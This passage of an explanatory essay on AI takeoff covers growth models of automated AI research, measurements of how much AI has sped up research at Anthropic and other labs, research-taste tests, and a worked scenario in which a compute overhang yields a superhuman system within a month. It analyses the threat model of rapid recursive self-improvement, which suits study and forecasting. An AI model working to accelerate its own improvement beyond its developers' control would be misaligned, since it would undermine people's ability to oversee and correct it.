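| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, about half of which normally comes from extra compute. Three years of progress without extra compute therefore takes six years' worth of software improvements.

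With every setting at its median, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. The first doubling of software takes about 11 days. The pace rises by only about 16 percent over the next eight doublings, then starts to fall because r has dropped below 1. Software doubles about 26 times over the whole year, fewer than if the pace had stayed constant after the jump. This equals a little over three years of progress. More dramatic results require a high r or a distant limit.

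In reality chips wouldn't stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds automated research in other sectors and an economy that reinvests its extra output in research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none would alone. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent elsewhere leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years.

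Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster without "a major paradigm shift". An AGI designed from first principles would be such a shift, so their probabilities apply mainly to systems developed along current lines.

### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, an improvement feeds back into research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a developer first has to build and train the next system. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time" and shows that it matters a great deal.

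Take a system that improves at a rate of A². If the feedback is continuous, A goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If it comes in rounds that each add A² to A, the sequence is:

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → about 3.3 million

This is extremely fast growth, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. A singularity requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
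- The gains must add up to more than any fixed limit, which is the boundlessness condition.

Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meet the Zeno condition, because together they take 4 years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. Adding the same amount in every round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly, but even enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

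Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, then continue at a steady, much higher percentage rate, and finally level off. Suppose each round improves software by 50 percent, and AI cuts the length of a round from a year to a month but no further. Growth would rise from 50 percent a year to about 130-fold a year and then hold steady, which for people living through it would be little different from a singularity.

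Training is probably the slowest part of a round today. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for leading models can take three months or more. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example of a 30-fold gain, developers use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and a factor of 10 to improve the model. When Davidson and Houlden added such a rule to their simulation, the results hardly changed. Their forecasts cover a few years' worth of progress, which doesn't require rounds to shrink to nearly zero length.

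The model also treats λ as constant however many researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that this would let enough researchers achieve anything at any speed. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing up work and combining the results, and those tools have to improve too.

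If the tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time boost.

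### The two routes in the model

Most of these estimates are based on current machine learning, so they fit an AGI trained to imitate humans better than one designed from first principles, for which several of the inputs would be different.

The first is how efficiently the AI learns at the start. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that the first AI able to do all AI research will learn 10⁴ times less efficiently than a person, and they count each factor of ten as about a year of recent AI progress. An AGI trained to imitate humans would have to close that gap through many rounds of research. For a from-scratch AGI that learned as efficiently as the brain, a single discovery would have closed the gap before AI began improving AI.

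A from-scratch AGI would also start closer to the limit on software improvement. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software can improve by a factor of 10¹¹ and r starts at 1.2. If r falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude left, it would be about 0.8 once the first factor of 10⁴ was used up, and the feedback loop would slow down from the start. This calculation deserves little weight, because r might be very different for a new kind of algorithm. But it shows that a from-scratch AGI could be the faster route overall and still have the weaker feedback loop. This fits Byrnes's view that the jump comes from the discovery and self-improvement adds little.

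A compute bottleneck that would hold back an imitator might hardly affect a from-scratch AGI if the new method needed little compute, because researchers could run more experiments. Suppose a full training run uses 1/3,100 as much compute as one for a leading language model, as the comparison with a lifetime of brain activity suggested, and σ is 0.83. A research team of the same size could run 3,100 times as many full-scale experiments. Extra labour could then raise the research input about 7,700-fold before a shortage of experiments prevented further gains, compared with 32-fold for the imitator.

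This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps its training runs small. If it scales up the new design until one run uses all its chips, a full-scale experiment takes as much compute as it does for a language model. The developer can use the overhang to train one very large system or to run thousands of small experiments, but not both at once.

Each round of improvement might also be shorter. If training runs take two weeks, as Byrnes expects, five rounds would take ten weeks, compared with fifteen months for five three-month runs. An imitator's rounds could get even longer if each generation had to write the next one's training text, because the work would grow as k², as Dearnaley describes. That problem may be small in AI research, where agents can test a change and learn from the result.

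The effect on λ is less clear. Trammell notes that copies of a current model tend to share the same biases, so a hundred of them may achieve little more than one. He expects further training and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more varied. A from-scratch AGI would learn continually by design, so its copies could specialize in different subjects and duplicate less of each other's work.

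| Quantity | From-scratch AGI | Imitator | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | No estimate | 2 to 32 times (Davidson and Houlden) | No, surveys and calculations only |
| Returns to research, r | No estimate | 0.4 to 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden) | Roughly, in related fields |
| Ease of replacing compute, σ | No estimate | 2.58 or −0.10 (Whitfill and Wu) | Roughly, at four companies |
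| Room for improvement | 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, if it starts level with the brain | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ (Davidson and Houlden) | No |
| Length of a training run | About two weeks (Byrnes's guess) | Three months or more (Chan and colleagues) | Yes, for imitators |

Nobody can replace the guesses and gaps in the middle column with measurements until somebody builds at least a weak from-scratch AGI. For imitators, the evidence could improve soon. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on λ, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the tools for parallel work improve. He suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it, to see when extra agents stop helping. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets, which would directly test how far labour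 can replace compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines when AI could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration, a less demanding condition than infinite growth. In a note, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes the paper's estimates as "very loose". The most uncertain part, according to the note, is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. AI companies have unreleased data on this.

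## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The language models that now help with AI research all began by imitating human text, so their effect on that research is direct evidence about takeoff from AI trained to imitate humans. AI companies mostly report how much of their code AI writes, or how much faster their staff work. Takeoff depends on how fast the models improve, which can stay the same even when both of those measures rise sharply. A researcher who codes ten times faster may still wait weeks for a training run, or spend the saved time on ideas that don't work.

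### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines of code and not their quality.

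Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold increase could mean when coding is only part of the job. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit. An engineer who spends half the day coding and half deciding what to build would, if coding became instantaneous, finish twice as many projects and so write twice as much code rather than eight times as much. Anthropic's engineers may therefore be using code in place of other work, for example by testing ideas they would once have thought through, or they may be writing code that wasn't worth the trouble before. In both cases, an extra line is probably worth less than it used to be.

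In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude studied how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Because Claude was grading its own role in the work, the rise is more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

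Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day worked by a human researcher. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experiments have, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

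Google DeepMind also uses AI to write most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes there, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October, staff answering informal Slack polls with emoji put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average.

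People are not good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR (2026) ran a new experiment, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those people may well be the ones AI helps most, so the results probably understate the benefit. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it considers its new data too unreliable to show by how much.

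METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

### How fast the models improve

The most direct measurement comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x.

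The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, which would make the later rise look steeper.

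METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and one Anthropic researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders can't settle how much each cause contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

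Public information also came late. In August, Anthropic said in its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using the private version of the report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

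AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before, when AI was doing much less of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration of the size METR found. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the speed-up at Anthropic seems to have come on top of the earlier one. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may exaggerate the change.

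In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

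The two statements are compatible if ideas have become harder to find and AI is making up for it, keeping the trend straight when progress would otherwise have slowed. People also use the term differently. Kavukcuoglu used it for AI that helps to build its successors, and ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that some companies count any contribution from AI while others require full autonomy. Still, a steady index at one leading developer is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling holds for the whole industry.

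METR also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and 3 in the second, so these three models alone would suggest a slowdown. METR found that Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, which is close to the longest METR can measure without new tasks.

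Even a real change in the trend might be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that progress sped up mainly because developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and suggests this scaling will probably last not much more than another year. If the length of tasks that models can do doubled every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, it would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. Models would be two years ahead of schedule but would then improve at the old rate.

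### Working back from the models to the researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of the models, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute, and AI researchers speed up only the software. Let s be the share of ordinary progress that comes from software. For total progress to double while compute grows as before, software has to improve faster by a factor of:

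1 + 1/s

The required speed-up in software progress is threefold if software normally provides half of the progress, and 2.5-fold if it provides two thirds. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, its speed grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because several months of faster progress have already used up the easier ideas.

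Ten is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since one number comes from a simple model and the other from emoji votes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a speed-up of about 5 would be enough to double progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the benefit it was observing, or a speed-up of about 40 if the fourfold answer was right. With estimates ranging from 5 to 40, we could infer little about how fast the models are improving even from an accurate measurement of a researcher's speed.

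### Can AI choose what to research?

AI is already much better than people at some well-defined research work. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

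Agents have also done well on open problems with a clear score. In an experiment Anthropic published in April, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

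People chose the problems and the scoring in these experiments. Two tests of what researchers call "taste", the ability to judge what is worth trying, gave very different results.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so better coding couldn't explain a better result. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held throughout, they began that period about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

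This result matters for the compute bottleneck in the growth equation. A steadily growing advantage in choosing experiments might remove that bottleneck, though a one-off advantage wouldn't. It is unknown whether the advantage can keep doubling, because there is a limit to how much a researcher can learn from even the best-chosen experiments.

*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, while the researchers estimated 77 percent for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These lower scores don't show that models are getting worse, because a model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent nineteen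 times out of twenty. Even the original 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. But if this kind of judgement were improving rapidly, the newer models should have scored higher.

The tests differ in whether the model finds out if it was right. In TasteVal it saw the results of one experiment before choosing the next, whereas in TASTE its judgement of a written proposal was compared with the opinions of experts. An Anthropic test falls in between. It asked models what to do next at 129 points in real work where a researcher had chosen badly. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the model's choice to the human's 51 percent of the time when the model was the best of November 2025, and 64 percent when it was the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had made a bad choice, the 64 percent doesn't show that Claude has better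 judgement than its researchers.

### Naam's doubts and the record of forecasters

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that the process will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

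A simple way to picture such a loop is to suppose that each improvement leads to further improvements worth a fraction g of the original. Those lead to more in turn, and the total is:

1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

A loop that has to become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach g = 1 has a g of 0.1 to 0.2 now. It adds 11 to 25 percent to each improvement and then dies out. At a g of 0.5 it would double each improvement, and at 0.9 it would multiply it by ten.

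Naam published this in September, less than six weeks before METR's report. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and it has since become harder to defend the broader claim that there was no acceleration at all. His main point still holds, because AI can double the pace of research once without the feedback loop being strong enough to keep raising it. Chan and colleagues also think the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but unlike Naam, they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

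Cotra finds that naively extrapolating METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her extrapolation holds only if the doubling is the start of a trend, and the doubling is only one measurement at one company. METR did find some support for a lasting change, since Anthropic's newer unreleased models continued the faster trend. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

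Past forecasts give some reason to distrust cautious ones. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, missed by the most, along with the general public, who did equally badly. Both groups expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

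Naam acknowledges this record and says he could be the next to be wrong. But the forecasts were about how far AI would get, and people can underestimate steady exponential growth just as easily as acceleration. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to be a little skeptical of what they say about their own laboratories.

### Smooth acceleration, a bottleneck or a coming jump

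Suppose AI makes part of research almost instantaneous and leaves the rest at its old speed. The rest might be human judgement, or waiting for chips. Then:

pace of research = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI can't speed up

A doubling of the pace means that half of the work is still left for humans. Any further speedup depends on how that share shrinks. In the table below, it falls steadily in the first case and stops falling in the second. In the last case it stops falling for a while, until AI learns to do nearly all of the remaining work.

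| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration | 50% left, pace 2 | 25% left, pace 4 | 12.5% left, pace 8 |
| Bottleneck | 50% left, pace 2 | 40% left, pace 2.5 | 40% left, pace 2.5 |
| Jump | 50% left, pace 2 | 40% left, pace 2.5 | 1% left, pace 100 |

All three begin with the doubling that METR found. Another year of measurements might distinguish smooth acceleration from the other two, but the error ranges could still overlap. If the error were proportional to that in METR's main estimate, a measured pace of 2.5 would have a range of about 2.0 to 3.7, and a pace of 4 would have a range of about 3.2 to 5.9. Benchmarks near their maximum score would make the difference even harder to see, because a model's score can't rise much on a test it has almost solved.

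Aggregate figures can also accelerate when no single developer's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total would have grown faster each year even if both companies had grown at constant rates.

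The current pace of AI research can't show whether progress is held back by a bottleneck or a year away from a jump, because the pace would be the same in both cases. Evidence about the remaining work is more useful. If most of that work is judgement, a model that acquires good judgement could take it over quickly. TasteVal suggests that models are acquiring such judgement, but TASTE suggests that they aren't. If most of the work is waiting for experiments, smarter models would help less. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, which would help to show whether judgement or experiments are the main constraint.

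Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but that researchers interviewed by METR described "signs of life". The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so AI may soon take over the rest, though progress would be slower if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

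### Why a from-scratch AGI would not show up in these data

All of these measurements come from work on language models. Anthropic observes that ideas as big as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude is very good at that kind of work. An AGI designed from first principles needs an idea as big as the Transformer, and a twofold speed-up in ordinary improvements doesn't show how much sooner such an idea would come. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that earlier attempts to use AI models to improve AI systems had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

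Byrnes expects his brain-like algorithm to stay obscure until shortly before it becomes superhuman. During that time, it would contribute nothing to a capabilities index or to the share of code that AI writes. The trend in language models, whether flat or steep, would therefore be no evidence about whether a brain-like algorithm would take off suddenly.

If language models are improving twice as fast as before, a new algorithm has less time to reach AGI before they do.

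## What would happen if imitators came first and then found a better design

Language models might gradually take over much of the world's intellectual work, and somebody might then use them to find a learning algorithm that gets far more out of the same chips. Liron Shapira expects roughly this order. In the February interview, he predicted that AI would first cause a wave of unemployment without using the brain's methods, then discover those methods and rapidly improve itself. Byrnes expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job loss, though he didn't want to commit to a figure.

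### Does it matter who finds it?

Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new design. *Foom & Doom 1* groups them with search engines and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, as tools that help whoever makes the discovery. He also isn't sure he would care if he were wrong. He considers the world before the shift a lesser problem, which most AI safety researchers are already working on, and wants to discuss the world after it.

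In the interview, Byrnes explained his doubt by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He thinks they would not build up science and technology as people did, because their new ideas would never get into their weights. But he grants that a language model might come up with an important new concept if existing knowledge contained everything it needed.

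That is a large concession, because Byrnes also thinks the core of intelligence is fairly simple and that neuroscientists have already published much of the detail. If the missing algorithm is only an idea or two beyond published work, then by his own account a language model could find it. His doubt is more reasonable if the algorithm requires a long chain of new ideas. Even then, Shapira suggests that a developer could have the model take notes and retrain it every few days.

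Who finds the design also affects what happens next. Companies with very large clusters would operate most of the AI agents searching for new algorithms, and they could run a promising design at full scale within days. A small group would have to rent chips first, which would give other people some time to notice. It might also publish the idea, and then anybody could use it.

### Alexander's estimate of the wait

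Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) addresses people who think AGI must be far off because language models can't reach it. Alexander grants the premise and estimates how long a new paradigm would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance as big as the transformer should take about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance as big as deep learning should take 16.

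His numbers fit this formula:

chance of an advance within x years = x ÷ (t + x)

The chance reaches 25 percent when x is a third of t, which is 3 years for an advance like the transformer and about 5 for one like deep learning. Alexander concludes that AGI could arrive around 2030 even if it needs a new paradigm. The formula also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer, or more than 48 for one like deep learning.

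Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to modern language models, which makes it possible to test the rule:

| Landmark | Date | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | about 10 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 43 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 7 |
| Transformer and language models | 2017 | 5 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 2 |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | – |

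Someone who applied the rule at a random moment in any of these gaps would have had an even chance of seeing the next landmark within the predicted time. Any list of dates would give the same result, so this doesn't support the rule. The rule predicts that the remaining wait will equal the time already waited, which is too short in the first half of every gap and long enough in the second.

A harder test applies the rule only at moments like the present one, nine years after a large advance. The list has one clear case, 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron. The rule would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1985, but deep learning didn't arrive until 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21 percent chance, so this case doesn't refute it, but one case can't support it either.

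The answer also depends on how large an advance AGI needs. If another one the size of reasoning models were enough, the rule would give a median of two years. But the rule estimates when some large advance will come, and that advance may not supply what language models lack. If only one large advance in three did, the 25 percent chance within three years would fall to about 8 percent. Alexander, however, treats the rule's dates as an upper bound, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI will increasingly do research too.

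Commenters under Byrnes's post disagree about this too. One puts the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20 percent even if the current wave of progress stalls, largely because experiments at the scale of a human lifetime of brain activity are becoming cheap. Another sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have been working for a long time and still haven't found the brain's core algorithm. Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years from 2025 overlaps heavily with Alexander's range. They disagree much more about what would happen after the discovery.

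### At the same rate, or faster?

Alexander expects a new design to start wherever language models stop and to continue at the same rate. He argues that leading developers won't risk much on anything else while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he thinks they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, until one lets progress resume.

Alexander is probably right about the starting point, because no company would replace its best model with a worse one. His claim about the rate is much more doubtful, and another part of the same essay counts against it. He points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have now done the scaling, so a leading developer could quickly give a new design enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain, and the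 new design should then improve faster than the transformer did.

Either prediction can be right, depending on the size of the compute overhang. If the new design needs about as much compute as the largest language models, it has to wait for new data centres as they do, and the old trend continues. If it needs a thousandth as much, it doesn't have to wait. Reasoning models, the most recent entry on Alexander's list, are somewhere between these cases. The pace of progress nearly doubled when they arrived, which is a noticeable change in the trend but far smaller than foom.

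Greenblatt also expects something closer to a bend in the trend, because developers would first combine a weak version of the new design with language models, so its early gains would add to existing progress. In the sequence he drew from the Go comparison, the new design takes a year or two and vast amounts of compute to overtake the best humans, after language models have automated much of human work. While the new algorithm is still inefficient, its progress would depend on how fast a developer can scale it up and the world can make chips. He notes that scaling up could be quick if the data centres built for language models were still available.

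### The first month with a thousandfold overhang

Suppose a company finds a design that reaches human level with a thousandth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra's training run. That is about 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain's compute over a human lifetime. Suppose the company also has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Astra run in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

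In thirty days these chips could do a third of an Astra run, which is enough for 333 human-level training runs. If all of them could work on a single run, it would take about two hours. Learning algorithms rarely divide up that well, so assume that each run uses 1 percent of the chips and takes nine days. The month might then go like this:

| Days | Share of the chips | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | All | Train 100 versions of the design side by side |
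| 10–30 | Half | Train one system with 117 times the human-level compute |
| 10–30 | Half | Run about 60,000 copies of the best version so far |

The number of copies is based on dividing the training compute by 30 years of experience, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second of experience. A copy that kept learning while it worked would need about the same number of operations per second. 60,000 copies running day and night for three weeks would work as many hours as 15,000 full-time employees do in a year.

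That is 500 times Byrnes's upper estimate of the research needed to get from the first impressive results to ASI. It might be enough even if his estimate is much too low, provided the work can be divided among many workers. The copies would also need chips for their experiments, and in this example those chips would have to come from the large training run.

The larger system's capability would depend on the returns to compute. Greenblatt's figures for Go are 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, which would mean a gain of 4 to 8 standard deviations. In practice he expects a return of 1.2, which would mean a gain of about 2.5, roughly the gap between a skilled person and the best in the world. So by the end of the month the company might have an AI well beyond any human, or one comparable to the best human in each field. In the latter case, it could still run thousands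 of copies of the AI.

Software that works on 3,000 chips often fails on 150,000, so a real company would probably take longer. But language models already write most of the code at some leading developers and could help fix such problems. The company would also have to stop whatever else its chips were doing, which would be easier if they were reserved for research than if they were serving paying customers.

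A design that needed as much compute as Astra would be only a third of the way through its first training run after the same thirty days. The imitators' main contribution to a jump may therefore be the data centres that companies built for them, even if the imitators play no part in discovering the better design.

A smaller company could rent the chips. The 2025 price quoted under Byrnes's post was about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At that price, one human-level run would cost about $630,000 and the whole month about $210 million.

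### Companies looking for another design

Some companies outside the established laboratories could afford that. David Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round ever in Europe, and added six "cofounders" in September, four of them former DeepMind colleagues, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sovereign AI, a British government fund that invested in the company, describes the goal as a "super learner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience rather than from human experience.

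Ineffable is the closest thing to a well-funded attempt to build AGI from scratch, but it has not yet shown any results. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects Ineffable's first public result, paper or demonstration around November 2027, most likely in games or simulated environments.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia invested after seeing SSI's secret research and agreed to increase SSI's compute about tenfold. An investor then said a model would launch in August, but FutureSearch found that none had appeared by 25 November and gave a 3 percent chance of any release or announcement in 2026.

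SSI may not have abandoned language models. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) cites unconfirmed reports of an SSI language model that updates its weights while it reads a document. If the reports are right, SSI has given an imitator the kind of learning that Byrnes thinks language models lack, which would be the sort of mixture Greenblatt predicts.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop. An earlier system from his team at Meta, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories where it had not been trained. It did this without learning from text, but picking up objects is still far from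 general intellectual work.

Richard Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn when their tasks keep changing, and that their method, continual backpropagation, prevents this by regularly resetting a few little-used units.

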